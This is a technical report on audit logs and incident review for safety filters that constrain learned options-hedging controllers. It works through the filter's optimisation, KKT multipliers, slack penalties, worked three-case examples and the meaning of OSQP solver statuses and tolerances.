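# Audit Logs and Incident Review for Safety Filters on Learned Trading Controllers

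## Learned controllers, safety filters and who oversees them in finance

A learned trading controller is a program that chooses trades by a rule it learned in training rather than one a programmer wrote. Finance researchers have studied such controllers mostly for hedging. For example, a dealer that has sold options trades other instruments, such as futures, to offset most of the change in its position's value as the market moves. Since a trained rule can produce a trade that nobody foresaw, some designs add a safety filter, a separate component that checks each proposed trade against limits and changes any trade that would break one. An audit log records what happened at each check. In an incident review, people at the firm use the log to find out why something went wrong and decide what to change.

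The textbook way to hedge an option is to compute how its value responds to small market moves and hold an offsetting position. This works cleanly only if trading is free and continuous, and real trading is neither. Deep hedging instead treats the whole sequence of trades, including their costs, as one optimisation problem. *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* (2026) cites two early papers, both from 2019. Buehler and colleagues framed hedging with trading costs as a machine-learning problem, and Kolm and Ritter linked hedging to reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program trades through many market paths, usually simulated, and receives a numerical reward at each step. An algorithm adjusts the program's parameters to favour choices that earned more reward. The result is a function, called a policy, that takes the state of the market and the firm's holdings and outputs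 a trade.

### From market data to the trading venue

Suppose a desk has sold S&P 500 options and the index drops. The learned controller takes in prices, volatilities and the desk's current holdings, and proposes an action, such as a sale of index futures. The safety filter calculates what the desk would hold after that trade and passes on either the same trade or an altered one. An execution algorithm may then split the order into smaller pieces. Before each piece leaves the firm's systems, pre-trade controls run simple checks on price, size and message rate. Orders that pass go to the trading venue. The venue reports what it filled, the desk's holdings change, and the process repeats.

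FMSB's *AI in Trading* (2026), a review from a private, market-led standards body for wholesale markets, describes a similar arrangement at an illustrative currency dealer. News and market data feed signal models, other models forecast prices, risk and trading costs, and reinforcement learning then tunes execution and the prices that clients see. Automated controls outside the AI layer check position, size and price limits before any trade goes out. The case describes no safety filter, which would recompute a trade to make it fit the limits.

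A pre-trade control is blunter, because it either lets an order through or stops it. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found that many run these checks on an internal server, so that an order in breach cannot leave the firm's gateway. The EU's securities regulator, ESMA, distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026). A hard block stops an order and the trader cannot override it, while a soft block warns the trader at a lower threshold and the trader may go ahead. ESMA also expects firms to apply size limits to both the original order and the slices it is split into, because a faulty slicing loop can send out more than the original order contained.

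After the filter approves an order, the gateway may still refuse it, or an error in slicing it may produce smaller orders that total more than the approved amount. A log that stops at the filter would record neither event.

### Why a trained policy gets a separate filter

A reviewer can read a hand-written hedging rule ("rebalance when exposure drifts past this level") and argue with it. A neural network's behaviour comes from a large set of numerical parameters, few of which mean anything alone, so a reviewer learns what it does mainly by feeding it inputs and watching the trades. FMSB expects attempts at explaining complex models to hit practical limits, and it advises firms to put more effort into monitoring outputs and into independent controls. ESMA, by contrast, says in a non-binding briefing that trading algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how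 AI affects their decisions. A filter can supply a reason for each change it makes to a trade, but it doesn't explain why the controller proposed the trade.

A learned controller can also inherit flaws from the simulated market it was trained in. *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on simulated prices and tested them on real market data. PPO, the best-known algorithm tested, stayed competitive with conventional hedges. But the agent behaved much as it had in simulation, so it is likely to share the shortcomings of the model that generated its training data. The paper acknowledges that its yearly samples were too small for strong statistical claims. Still, the mechanism is plausible enough to worry a risk manager, since a flaw in the simulator would affect the agent's trading consistently rather than cause an occasional odd trade.

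*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a control-engineering paper that does not cover trading, explains why training a controller to respect limits is not enough. Methods that build safety into the training objective generally treat it as a soft constraint and tolerate temporary violations. A filter can support stronger formal guarantees because it acts on every action. Cao and colleagues divide a filter into a monitor that measures the safety margin, a fallback policy that supplies a safe action, and an intervention rule that decides when the fallback takes over.

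However, the same paper also describes a drawback of the filter. It can turn several different unsafe proposals into the same executed action, which leaves the learning algorithm with little information about which proposal was worse.

### The filter as an optimisation problem

Write the proposed action as a vector $u^{\text{nom}}$, with one number per instrument to buy or sell. The simplest filter picks, from all trades that satisfy the limits, the one nearest to $u^{\text{nom}}$. A proposal that already satisfies them goes through untouched. The most detailed version for trading comes from Zhang (2025), in *Tail-Safe Hedging*, a proposal from Peking University, which solves this problem at each step:

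$$\min_{u,\ \zeta \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,d^\top H\,d + c^\top u + \rho \sum_i \zeta_i \quad \text{subject to the limits.}$$

Here $d = u - u^{\text{nom}}$ is the filter's change to the proposal, and the matrix $H$ weights the change in each instrument. The vector $c$ holds linear trading costs. Each entry of $\zeta$ is a slack, the amount by which the optimiser may exceed one softened limit. The large number $\rho$ penalises slack, so the optimiser should use it only when the limits cannot all be met without it. If the limits define a convex set and some trade satisfies them all without slack, the problem has exactly one solution. The same inputs then lead to the same trade, up to the solver's numerical tolerance, which makes it possible to recompute a past decision from stored data.

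Completing the square shows that, because of the cost term $c$, the filter selects the permitted trade closest to $u^{\text{nom}} - H^{-1}c$ rather than $u^{\text{nom}}$. When $c$ is nonzero, the final trade will usually differ from the proposal even when every limit is far away. Zhang nevertheless counts any difference between the two as an interception and logs an explanation for it. A firm that copied this test would fill its log with interceptions that no limit caused.

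Some limits concern the trade itself, such as its maximum size, and the solver can check those directly. Others concern the state that the trade leads to. For these the filter uses a control barrier function, a tool from control engineering: a function $h(x)$ of the state that is zero or positive exactly when the limit holds. For a cap on leverage (exposure relative to capital), $h$ is the cap minus current leverage, or in plain words the room left. The discrete-time barrier condition is

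$$h(x_{t+1}) \ \ge\ (1-\kappa\Delta t)\,h(x_t),$$

where $\Delta t$ is the length of a step and $\kappa$ a positive constant that the designer picks. The room left may shrink by at most the fraction $\kappa\Delta t$ in one step. If $\kappa\Delta t$ is 0.2 and leverage stands 1.0 below its cap, the next trade must leave at least 0.8, the one after that at least 0.64, and so on, which slows the approach well before the cap. At $\kappa\Delta t = 1$ the condition demands only that the limit hold at the next step. Above 1 the right-hand side turns negative and the condition would permit a breach.

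After a breach, the filter can meet its condition with zero slack while the firm is still over its limit. Suppose a market jump has pushed leverage 1.0 over the cap, so that $h = -1$. With the same setting, the condition requires $h$ to be at least $-0.8$ at the next step, which is still over the cap. Zero slack alone therefore does not show that a limit held.

The solver uses a predicted next state, $f(x_t)+g(x_t)u_t$, because the actual one is not yet known. The prediction comes from a local model of how the trade and the passage of time will change the state.

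### Tail-Safe: task, limits and guarantee

Zhang built Tail-Safe to hedge positions exposed both to the S&P 500 and to the VIX, an index of the volatility that S&P 500 option prices imply for the next 30 days. The training objective is the average loss in the worst few per cent of outcomes, starting at around the worst 10 per cent and tightening to 2.5. The filter then imposes these limits:

- **Position and leverage limits.** Caps on trade size, plus barrier functions for leverage, short positions and cumulative losses.
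- **No-trade band.** The hedge's exposure after the trade must lie within an ellipsoid around a target exposure. Despite the name, the band does not forbid trading inside it, and it forces a trade when exposure has drifted outside.
- **Rate cap.** The trade may differ from the previous step's trade by no more than a set amount.
- **Sign gate.** The trade must point the same way as every one of a set of signals, by at least a threshold.

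In the printed formula, only the barrier limits have slack, so the band, the rate cap and the gate can conflict. A sharp market move may push exposure so far from target that no trade within the rate cap can bring it back into the band. A trade of zero scores zero against every signal, so any gate threshold above zero rules out doing nothing, and if two signals point in opposite directions, it rules out every trade. Near option expiry, Zhang shrinks both the band and the rate cap and argues that this keeps the problem solvable. It is hard to see how, since tightening a limit can only remove permitted trades at that step. OSQP, the solver the paper names, accepts only linear constraints, but the band and the rate cap are quadratic, so an implementation has to approximate them or use another solver.

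The guarantee is a theorem about one step, applied again at each later step. It assumes that all the barrier limits hold now and that the problem has a solution with every slack at zero. It also assumes that the true next state differs from the predicted one by no more than a known bound $\bar w$, and that the filter enforces a safety margin of at least $L\bar w$ on top of the barrier condition, where $L$ limits how fast $h$ can change as the state changes. Under these assumptions, all the barrier limits also hold at the next step. Model error can lower $h$ by at most $L\bar w$, and the margin covers that loss, so the next value of $h$ is at least $(1-\kappa\Delta t)h(x_t)$, which is not negative as long as $\kappa\Delta t$ is at most 1.

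Two of those conditions are easy to miss in an implementation. The optimisation problem as printed contains no margin. With zero slack, it requires only that the predicted state meet the barrier condition, so a position at its limit could end up over it by as much as $L\bar w$. The theorem as stated requires only that $\kappa$ be positive, but the result also depends on the upper bound on $\kappa\Delta t$. When the problem has no solution, Zhang specifies only a penalty and a log entry, and does not guarantee that the limits hold.

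All the tests ran in a simulated market. The simulator builds a surface of option prices that offers no riskless profit from a fixed set of positions, derives matching S&P 500 and VIX movements from it, and sends orders to an artificial order book with spreads and price impact. Stress runs vary the volatility surface, the link between share prices and volatility, trading costs and time to expiry. Against a baseline that Zhang labels "QP-only", Tail-Safe lost less in the worst 1 to 3 per cent of outcomes and did about as well in the middle. When the same filter was applied to a controller trained for average results, the limits held just as well but the worst losses did not reliably improve, which suggests that the filter enforces the limits and the training shapes the losses. The headline result is zero violations whenever the problem is solvable with zero slack, but the paper says that this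 holds by construction, so it tests the code more than the idea's performance in a market. The simulator also leaves out order priority, better-informed counterparties and the splitting of trades across venues, and the tests did not replay historical data.

The point from Cao and colleagues applies here because the controller trained with the filter switched on. Its reward falls when the filter uses slack or the solver fails, but an ordinary intervention does not directly reduce it. The controller may therefore keep proposing trades that the filter has to cut, and a high intervention rate in the log may reflect habits learned in training rather than a change in the market.

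### Who reads the logs

Zhang names six functions inside a firm as owners of the filter's signals. Their needs differ too much for one screen to meet them all.

| Function | Its job here | What it needs from the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Trader | Runs the hedge during the day | Which limit changed the trade and by how much, quickly enough to step in |
| Market risk | Sets and watches exposure limits | How often each limit binds and how close exposure runs to it |
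| Model validation | Checks the controller and filter independently of their builders | Inputs, settings and software versions that allow it to recompute a decision |
| Compliance | Checks conduct against market rules | A plain reason for each changed trade, and who altered which limit |
| Operations | Keeps the systems running | Solving times, failed runs and uses of the fallback |
| Internal audit | Checks that the other functions did their work | Records nobody could quietly edit, with sign-offs and times |

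Zhang's scheme sends slack to model risk management (the function that contains model validation) and compliance, solver failures to operations, and frequently binding limits to market risk and then to the trader. It lists internal audit as an owner but sends it no signal. That may be sensible, because auditors who answer daily alerts end up auditing their own work. The scheme also omits the developers who trained the controller, which is harder to defend. FMSB wants two named people for every trading agent, one who owns the code and one who owns its use in the business, and the code owner is the person who can fix a problem that arose in training.

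Staff in these functions do not always know enough to use what they receive. The FCA found that compliance staff at some of the ten firms it reviewed had too little technical knowledge to challenge trading behaviour. A log full of solver codes would be of little use to them. The FCA also found that in some cases nobody had clearly documented who owned a control.

### How far such controllers are in live use

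The clearest public report of learned hedging at a named bank is an old, undated Risk.net article, *JP Morgan turns to machine learning for options hedging*. It describes the bank using machine learning to hedge part of its book of plain index options. Hans Buehler, then one of the bank's heads of equities analytics, said the extra speed let the bank quote larger volumes. A follow-up, *JP Morgan quants are building deep hedging 2.0*, covers work on a version that could hedge any options book instead of learning one at a time.

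Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests modest use of learned controllers in finance. *Deep Hedging with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that hedging programs in production still rely on a few hand-tuned rules, but this is background to its own proposal, not a survey finding. FMSB's review, the broadest source, reports that its members mostly use AI in smaller modules, such as price or liquidity forecasts, within larger trading systems that humans supervise. It reports no fully autonomous AI trading in wholesale markets. FMSB's members have an interest in showing that their existing controls suffice, which is a reason to treat this account with some caution. Reinforcement learning appears in two illustrative cases in the review, including one about two bond dealers whose agents adjust their own quotes, but neither case describes a real firm.

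Broader statements about AI in trading provide little information about hedging. ESMA (2026) referred to the "extended use" of AI in algorithmic trading when it announced its briefing, which covers everything from forecasts to order routing. Finance Magnates' *FCA's Landmark AI Review Lands After the Agents Already Arrived* reports that at least ten brokers and platform vendors connected AI agents to live client accounts in the first half of 2026. This shows how fast firms will hand live accounts to software, but trading for retail clients is a different business from hedging a dealer's options.

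The published evidence on combining a learned hedger with an optimisation-based filter comes only from simulation. *Tail-Safe Stochastic-Control SPX-VIX Hedging* (Zhang, 2025), a companion paper with a similar filter, states that it presents no live backtests on real data. (The abstract printed on it belongs to another paper, about portfolio trading.) The public evidence gathered here includes no figures from a named firm on a filter in live trading. Outsiders would learn far more from such figures, with counts of interventions and of steps where the solver found no solution, than from another simulation.

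## What the solver reports: active constraints, slack and status

Zhang's filter outputs the same set of signals at every step, and anyone investigating why a trade changed will start with them. The paper describes most of them in only a phrase, which is too little detail to implement them. In the definitions below, $u_t$ is the trade the filter chooses at step $t$.

| Signal | Definition |
|---|---|
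| Active set | The limits that hold with exact equality at $u_t$, counting any slack |
| Multiplier | How fast the optimiser's objective would fall per unit of extra room in a limit |
| Tightest constraint | The active limit that matters most. Zhang gives no formula but uses multipliers to display tightness |
| Rate utilisation | $\lVert u_t-u_{t-1}\rVert_2 / r_{\max}$, the change from the previous trade as a share of the rate cap |
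| Gate score | $\min_j \langle u_t, s_j\rangle - \delta$, where the $s_j$ are the signals the trade must agree with and $\delta$ is the threshold |
| Slack total | $\sum_i \zeta_i$, the sum of all slacks |
| Solver status | The optimiser's report of how its run ended |
| Solve time | How long the run took |

OSQP's programming reference says the solver returns the solution, one multiplier per constraint row, a status, some error measures and several timings. Zhang says the solver returns the active set and all the other per-step signals, but the filter's own code has to work out any signals not on that list. A bug in that code can make the log wrong even when every trade is correct. OSQP times setup, updating, solving and polishing separately and adds a total, and Zhang does not say which figure to log. None of these timings includes the time the filter spends fetching data and building the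 problem, which also delays the order.

Rate utilisation measures how much the trade changed, not how large it was. A desk that buys 40 contracts at every step has a utilisation of zero while its position grows by 40 each time. If the gateway blocked part of the previous trade, the firm also has to decide whether "previous trade" means the amount the filter approved or the amount the market filled.

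Zhang computes the gate score on the final trade, and the filter only accepts final trades that score zero or more, so every solved step passes the gate. Zhang also suggests an alert for when too few trades pass, but under this definition it could fire only when the solver fails. To show what the gate stops, the filter would have to score the proposed trade as well. Rate utilisation has the same limitation, because it cannot exceed 1 on a final trade that respects the cap, however far the proposed trade overshot it.

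### Where the multipliers come from

Suppose for now that every limit is linear in the trade. Write the barrier limits, which may take slack, as $a_i^\top u \le b_i + \zeta_i$, and the others as $e_k^\top u \le f_k$. The standard method gives each limit a multiplier ($\mu_i$ for a barrier limit, $\nu_k$ for another limit, $\eta_i$ for the condition $\zeta_i \ge 0$) and adds the limits to the objective:

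$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac{1}{2}d^\top H d + c^\top u + \rho\sum_i \zeta_i + \sum_i \mu_i\,(a_i^\top u - b_i - \zeta_i) + \sum_k \nu_k\,(e_k^\top u - f_k) - \sum_i \eta_i\zeta_i .$$

At the optimum, the derivatives with respect to $u$ and to each $\zeta_i$ are zero:

$$H(u-u^{\text{nom}}) + c + \sum_i \mu_i a_i + \sum_k \nu_k e_k = 0, \qquad \rho - \mu_i - \eta_i = 0 .$$

No multiplier may be negative, and a multiplier must be zero if its limit has slack. These requirements and the limits make up the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. For a convex problem with linear limits, a trade is optimal exactly when it satisfies these conditions for some set of multipliers.

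The first equation, rearranged, splits the filter's change into parts:

$$u-u^{\text{nom}} = -H^{-1}c \;-\; \sum_i \mu_i H^{-1}a_i \;-\; \sum_k \nu_k H^{-1}e_k .$$

The filter's change to the proposed action is the sum of one part from the cost term and one from each limit with a nonzero multiplier. This breakdown is the best mathematical basis for a logged explanation. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) covers the case of a single barrier and no cost term, where the final action equals the proposed action plus the multiplier times the direction in which the action raises the barrier value.

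The second equation caps each barrier multiplier at $\rho$, because $\eta_i$ cannot be negative. If the optimiser uses any slack on a limit, $\eta_i$ must be zero and the multiplier equals the setting $\rho$ exactly, so it does not indicate whether the trade exceeds the limit by one contract or by a hundred.

### Three steps of one hedge

In this example, a desk trades a single futures contract under a position cap of 500. The barrier function is the room left, $h = 500 - q$, where $q$ is the position. With $\kappa\Delta t = 0.5$, one trade may use at most half of that room. The learned controller proposes buying 50 contracts. The rate cap lets each trade differ from the last by at most 30 contracts. The objective has no linear cost and $H = 1$, so a trade $d$ contracts away from the proposal has an objective value of $d^2/2$.

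In case A the position is 460 and the last trade was +10. The room left is 40, so the barrier allows at most +20, while the rate cap allows anything from −20 to +40. The permitted trade nearest to +50 is +20. The first KKT equation is $(20-50)+\mu = 0$, so the barrier's multiplier is 30. The multiplier is the rate at which the objective falls as the barrier allows a larger trade. If the barrier allowed one more contract, the filter would buy 21 and the objective would fall from 450 to 420.5, a drop of 29.5. The drop per contract approaches 30 as the increase gets smaller.

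The multiplier of 30 depends on how the designer wrote the objective and is not an amount of money. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) study similar filters around agents in simulated robotics tasks. They minimise the squared change without the factor of one half, which would give the same trade a multiplier of 60.

Case B is identical except that the slack penalty is only 10 per contract. From +20, moving one contract closer to the proposal reduces the penalty for departing from it by almost 30 and adds 10 in slack penalty. The reduction shrinks as the trade approaches +50 and reaches 10 per contract at +40, where the filter stops. It has used 20 contracts of slack, although +20 would have needed none. The rate cap is active because +40 is also the most it allows, but its multiplier is zero because $(40-50)+10$ is already zero without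 it.

In case C the position is 520 and the last trade was +40. This could happen if the desk bought 40 under a position cap of 600 and market risk then lowered the cap to 500. The barrier now requires the desk to halve its excess of 20 by selling at least 10, but the rate cap requires it to buy at least 10, so no trade satisfies both. With a large penalty on slack, say 1,000, the filter buys 10, the smallest purchase the rate cap allows, and uses 20 contracts of slack.

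| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position before | 460 | 460 | 520 |
| Last trade | +10 | +10 | +40 |
| Slack penalty | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Barrier allows | up to +20 | up to +20 | −10 or lower |
| Rate cap allows | −20 to +40 | −20 to +40 | +10 to +70 |
| Filter's answer | +20 | +40 | +10 |
| Slack total | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Barrier multiplier | 30 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Rate-cap multiplier | 0 | 0 | 960 |
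| Rate utilisation | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Position after | 480 | 500 | 530 |

Cases B and C look alike in Zhang's per-step log. Both have the same two active limits, a slack total of 20, full rate utilisation and a status of solved. But in case B someone set the penalty too low, and the desk ends exactly at its cap. In case C the desk was over its cap and the filter made it buy more. Zhang's fuller explanation record, which the filter writes whenever it changes a trade, adds the multiplier of the tightest limit. If that limit is the barrier, the multiplier equals the slack penalty in both cases. The rate cap's multiplier would distinguish the cases, since it is zero in B and 960 in C.

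Case B also shows that slack can be positive without a breach of the underlying limit. The barrier condition required 20 contracts of room to remain under the position cap, and none did, so the slack was 20 even though the position did not exceed the cap.

### Slack that a higher penalty would remove

The penalty in case B was too low because it was below 30, the multiplier from case A. In general, if the problem without slack has a solution and $\rho$ is larger than every barrier multiplier in it, the filter will use no slack. Kushwaha and Biron state and prove this for their filter, and the KKT conditions show why it works. The optimal trade and multipliers from the problem without slack, together with $\zeta_i = 0$ and $\eta_i = \rho - \mu_i > 0$ for every $i$, satisfy all the conditions of the softened problem, so the same trade is optimal there too. A penalty with this property is called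 exact. Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000), in *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*, applied the idea to controllers that optimise over a predicted future.

The required penalty changes from step to step. If the controller in case A proposed buying 500 instead of 50, the multiplier without slack would be 480. A penalty of 100, more than three times what the original proposal required, would be too low, and the filter would buy 40. A fixed penalty can work for months and then fail on the most extreme proposal, which is when the desk needs the filter most. Clipping proposals to a plausible range before they reach the filter helps bound the multipliers. Zhang asks only for a "sufficiently large" penalty and gives no value or range.

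Some filters penalise the square of the slack instead, in which case no finite penalty is exact. In case A, a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}w\zeta^2$ gives a slack of $30/(1+w)$, or about 0.03 contracts for $w = 1{,}000$. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes this effect and adds that positive slack does not by itself show that the hard limit was impossible to meet. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses the penalty to balance performance against safety, with slack as one of the signals that guide the balance. Some slack is normal in such a design, so an alarm on any positive slack would sound almost every time a limit became active.

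A second optimisation can determine whether slack was avoidable. It keeps the hard limits, leaves out the proposal and minimises total slack. In case B the minimum is 0, so all 20 contracts of slack were avoidable. In case C the minimum is 20, so none were. The extra run takes time, but it is needed only on steps with slack and can happen after the order is sent.

The amount of slack also depends on what the filter requires after a breach. Zhang's condition requires progress back towards the limit. Kushwaha and Biron's rule requires only that the breach get no worse, apart from a safety margin. This makes the problem solvable more often but does not bring the system back towards the limit. Without the margin, their rule would put the slack in case C at 10 rather than 20, for the same purchase of 10 contracts. A firm that switches from Zhang's condition to this rule will see its slack figures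 fall even if its trading stays the same.

The total slack is even less informative when there are several barrier limits, because it mixes units. A leverage ratio that is 0.1 too high and a position that is 20 contracts too large add up to 20.1, which has no meaningful unit. Worse, Zhang's objective applies the same penalty $\rho$ to both. If the limits conflict, the optimiser may favour breaching the leverage limit merely because leverage is a small number. Reporting each slack in its own units avoids the meaningless sum, but correcting the optimiser's bias requires a separate penalty for each limit.

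### Active limits and the "tightest" one

A constraint can be called "active" because it holds with equality or because it has a nonzero multiplier. In Case B, the rate cap is active only in the first sense, so the active set is defensible with or without it. *OSQP* (Stellato, Banjac and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the solver, uses multipliers to identify active constraints when refining a solution. A log built on OSQP could easily mix the two meanings if one module tests for equality and another tests multipliers.

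Zhang's introduction announces a lemma under which tightness indicators and multipliers "map one-to-one" to interventions by business rules, but the paper's Lemma 1 is about the effect of a bounded disturbance on a barrier function. Case B suggests that the announced result would need extra conditions. Only the barrier has a nonzero multiplier in that case, but if either the barrier or the rate cap is removed, the other still cuts the trade to 40. The question of which limit caused the cut therefore has no single answer.

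Sometimes the multipliers are not unique. If case A also had a trade-size cap of 20, two limits would stop the trade at the same point, and the KKT conditions would require only that their two multipliers add up to 30. Splits of 30 and 0 or 15 and 15 would both be valid. Stellato and colleagues designed OSQP to accept such overlapping limits. By default, OSQP starts its search from the previous solution, and the split it returns may depend on that starting point. The limit named in the "tightest" column can therefore depend on the previous step.

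Units can also change the ranking. In case C the barrier's multiplier is 1,000 and the rate cap's is 960, so the barrier ranks as the tightest limit. If the rate cap is written in blocks of ten contracts instead, the limit and the trade stay the same, but one unit of extra room is ten times as large. The rate cap's multiplier therefore becomes 9,600, and the rate cap ranks as the tightest.

OSQP returns one signed multiplier for each row that has both a lower and an upper bound. The multiplier is positive when the upper bound is active and negative when the lower bound is active. The rate cap in case C therefore has a multiplier of −960, and a dashboard that ranks constraints by raw multiplier instead of magnitude would put it at the bottom.

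Splitting the trade into parts with the KKT equation avoids the unit problem because every part is in contracts. In case A, the split shows clearly that the barrier removed 30 contracts. In case C, by the same method, the barrier removed 1,000 and the rate cap added back 960. The arithmetic is right, but the size of both figures comes from the slack penalty. When limits conflict, the log should list all the conflicting limits rather than just one.

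### Cost shifts, gates and conflicts without slack

The example also shows that the cost term can change a trade when no constraint is active. Suppose the position is 300 and the last trade was +40, so a purchase of 50 violates no constraint. With a linear cost of $c = 2$ per contract, the filter buys 48 instead. The active set is empty and every multiplier is zero, yet Zhang's log would record an interception.

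A fixed linear term is also a poor model of trading costs. Selling makes $u$ negative, so $c^\top u$ becomes a reward, and with $c = 2$ a proposed sale of 50 becomes a sale of 52. Giving $c$ the sign of the proposed trade fixes that case but not small trades, since a proposal to buy 1 contract still becomes a sale of 1. Real costs depend on the absolute size of the trade, and with an absolute-value cost the filter would not trade in this case. Whatever the cost model, a log can separate the effect of the limits from that of the cost by comparing the final trade with the trade the filter would choose with the cost term but without the limits. Only a difference beyond numerical error counts as an intervention.

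The sign gate can create slack that is logged as barrier slack. Suppose the position is again 520 and the last trade was zero. The barrier requires a sale of at least 10, which the rate cap allows. Suppose also that a gate with one signal favouring buying and a threshold of 5 requires a trade of +5 or more. The barrier has a slack variable and the gate does not, so with a large penalty the filter buys 5 contracts, although the desk is already over its position cap, and records 15 contracts of barrier slack.

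If the last trade had been −40, the problem would have no solution. The rate cap would require a trade between −70 and −10, the gate would require at least +5, and neither constraint allows slack. The slack total would then be undefined. A logging program that fills empty fields with zero would record a step with no slack, and only the status would show the failure. A trade of zero would miss the gate's minimum by 5 and change the previous trade by 40, which is 1.33 times the rate cap. A fallback of "no trade" may still be the sensible choice, but the log should show that it breaks both limits.

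For such steps, OSQP can produce a certificate of infeasibility, as *The solver*, a page of its documentation, explains. The certificate gives each limit a weight, chosen so that the trade cancels out of the weighted sum and leaves an impossible inequality. Here the weights are +1 on the rate cap and −1 on the gate, up to a common factor. The rate cap requires $u \le -10$. The gate requires $u \ge 5$, which its weight turns into $-u \le -5$. Adding the two gives $0 \le -15$. The nonzero weights identify the limits in conflict, and with this scaling the 15 is the gap between them. Zhang's list of signals omits the certificate, though a reviewer would probably first ask which limits conflicted.

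### Limits that the solver only approximates

The rate cap is a range for one instrument but a disc for two, and OSQP's linear constraints can only approximate a disc. The easiest substitute is a square that limits each instrument's change to 30. Suppose the last trade was zero and the filter now buys 25 of each instrument. Neither linear limit is active, the slack is zero and the status is solved, but the true change is $\sqrt{25^2+25^2} \approx 35.4$, or 118 per cent of the cap. A smaller square inside the disc would prevent this but would also block some trades that the real cap allows. In the companion paper, Zhang instead caps the sum of the absolute trade sizes, which linear constraints can express exactly. The no-trade band raises the same difficulty.

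Barrier functions can be curved too. Zhang replaces a curved one with its tangent at the proposed trade and solves once per step. The tangent is most accurate near the proposal, so the error tends to grow as the filter moves the trade further away. Suppose the room left after a trade of $u$ contracts is $100 - 0.1u^2$ and the barrier condition requires at least 60. The true limit is +20, but the tangent at a proposal of +50 puts it at +29. The solver returns +29 with zero slack, and the room left is about 16. A second pass, with a new tangent at +29, gives +21.4. Zhang's troubleshooting notes suggest two passes when the problem often has no solution, but nothing in this step's log would prompt anyone to try that.

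The remedy is to recompute every limit in its original form after the solver finishes, using the trade that will be sent. For example, at a position of 459, the barrier allows a trade of 20.5 contracts. If the code then rounds up to 21, the trade exceeds the limit even though the solver's solution met it.

Even an exact barrier condition applies to the predicted next state, which may differ from the actual one. Kushwaha and Biron tested how well the usual safety margin covers this prediction error. They set the margin to cover about 95 per cent of the errors in data from one control policy, then measured how often it covered the errors of policies produced by reinforcement learning. Median coverage was 31 per cent on one simulated drone task, and the lowest figure across the drone tasks was 3 per cent. They traced the failure to the training data, in which the original policy had varied its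 actions too little for the model to learn what other actions would do. Data with deliberately varied actions restored coverage to between 88 and 96 per cent. These results are for drones, but a market-impact model fitted to the cautious trades of an old hedging rule could fail in the same way when a learned controller starts to trade differently.

Their analysis also shows that a prediction error larger than the margin does no harm if the trade left enough room beyond what the filter required. They call a limit "near active" when that extra room is smaller than the margin. The active set lists only the limits with no extra room, so it omits near-active ones. A log that records the remaining room for every limit is therefore more informative than the active set alone.

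### What OSQP's statuses mean

OSQP returns a text status and a number after each run. Its *Status values and errors* page lists the current numbers, which differ from those in an older edition of the page.

| Status | Current code | Older code | Meaning for a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 1 | 1 | The answer meets the set tolerances |
| Solved inaccurate | 2 | 2 | The answer meets tolerances ten times looser |
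| Primal infeasible | 3 | −3 | No trade satisfies all the hard limits |
| Primal infeasible inaccurate | 4 | 3 | As above, on the looser test |
| Dual infeasible | 5 | −4 | The objective has no lowest value |
| Dual infeasible inaccurate | 6 | 4 | As above, on the looser test |
| Maximum iterations reached | 7 | −2 | The solver used up its iterations |
| Run time limit reached | 8 | −6 | The solver ran out of time |
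| Problem non convex | 9 | −7 | The quadratic cost is invalid |
| Interrupted by user | 10 | −5 | Someone or something stopped the run |
| Unsolved | 11 | −10 | There is no answer |

A status code of 3 or 4 in a log is ambiguous unless the reader knows the OSQP version. A 4 used to mean that the objective probably had no minimum, but now means that the limits probably conflict. OSQP also has a separate list of error codes, in which 1 means invalid input data rather than success. Storing the status text avoids most of this ambiguity.

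Zhang's filter treats every status other than "optimal" as a failure, but OSQP has no status of that name. "Solved" clearly counts as optimal. The firm must decide whether "solved inaccurate" does too, and its choice will affect how many failures the log contains. Dual infeasibility and non-convexity should never occur in this filter, because a positive definite $H$ and a positive slack penalty guarantee that the objective has a minimum. If either status appears, someone should look for a coding error before looking at the market. The absence of both doesn't rule out a coding error, because OSQP may fail to detect a slightly non-convex problem, according to OSQP's documentation.

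The time limit is also worth checking, because OSQP's *Solver settings* gives a default of $10^{10}$ seconds, which is effectively no limit. Unless someone changes it, a slow run will either stop at the default maximum of 4,000 iterations or finish late with a status of solved. A trading desk could then receive a solution that is correct for the data the solver was given but out of date because the market has moved.

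### Tolerances, and how much slack counts

OSQP approaches the solution in small steps and stops when two errors are small enough. The primal error measures how far the answer is from satisfying the limits. The dual error measures how far it is from satisfying the first KKT equation and its counterpart for slack. If $A$ is the matrix of limits, $x$ the solver's current answer and $z$ its separate estimate of $Ax$, kept within the limits, the allowed primal error is

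$$\varepsilon_{\text{prim}} = \varepsilon_{\text{abs}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rel}}\,\max\{\lVert Ax\rVert_\infty, \lVert z\rVert_\infty\}.$$

Both $\varepsilon_{\text{abs}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{rel}}$ are 0.001 by default. In case A the largest entry of $Ax$ is 20, so the solver may stop with an error of 0.021 contracts, or 0.21 if the status is "solved inaccurate". Either error is harmless on its own. But the formula uses the largest entry across all the limits to set one tolerance for every row. If the same problem also has a limit on dollar exposure, and exposure is 100 million, the allowed error rises to about 100,000 in each row, including the row that counts contracts. The answer may still be accurate, but a status of "solved" no longer shows that it is. Putting all the limits on a similar scale before solving prevents this.

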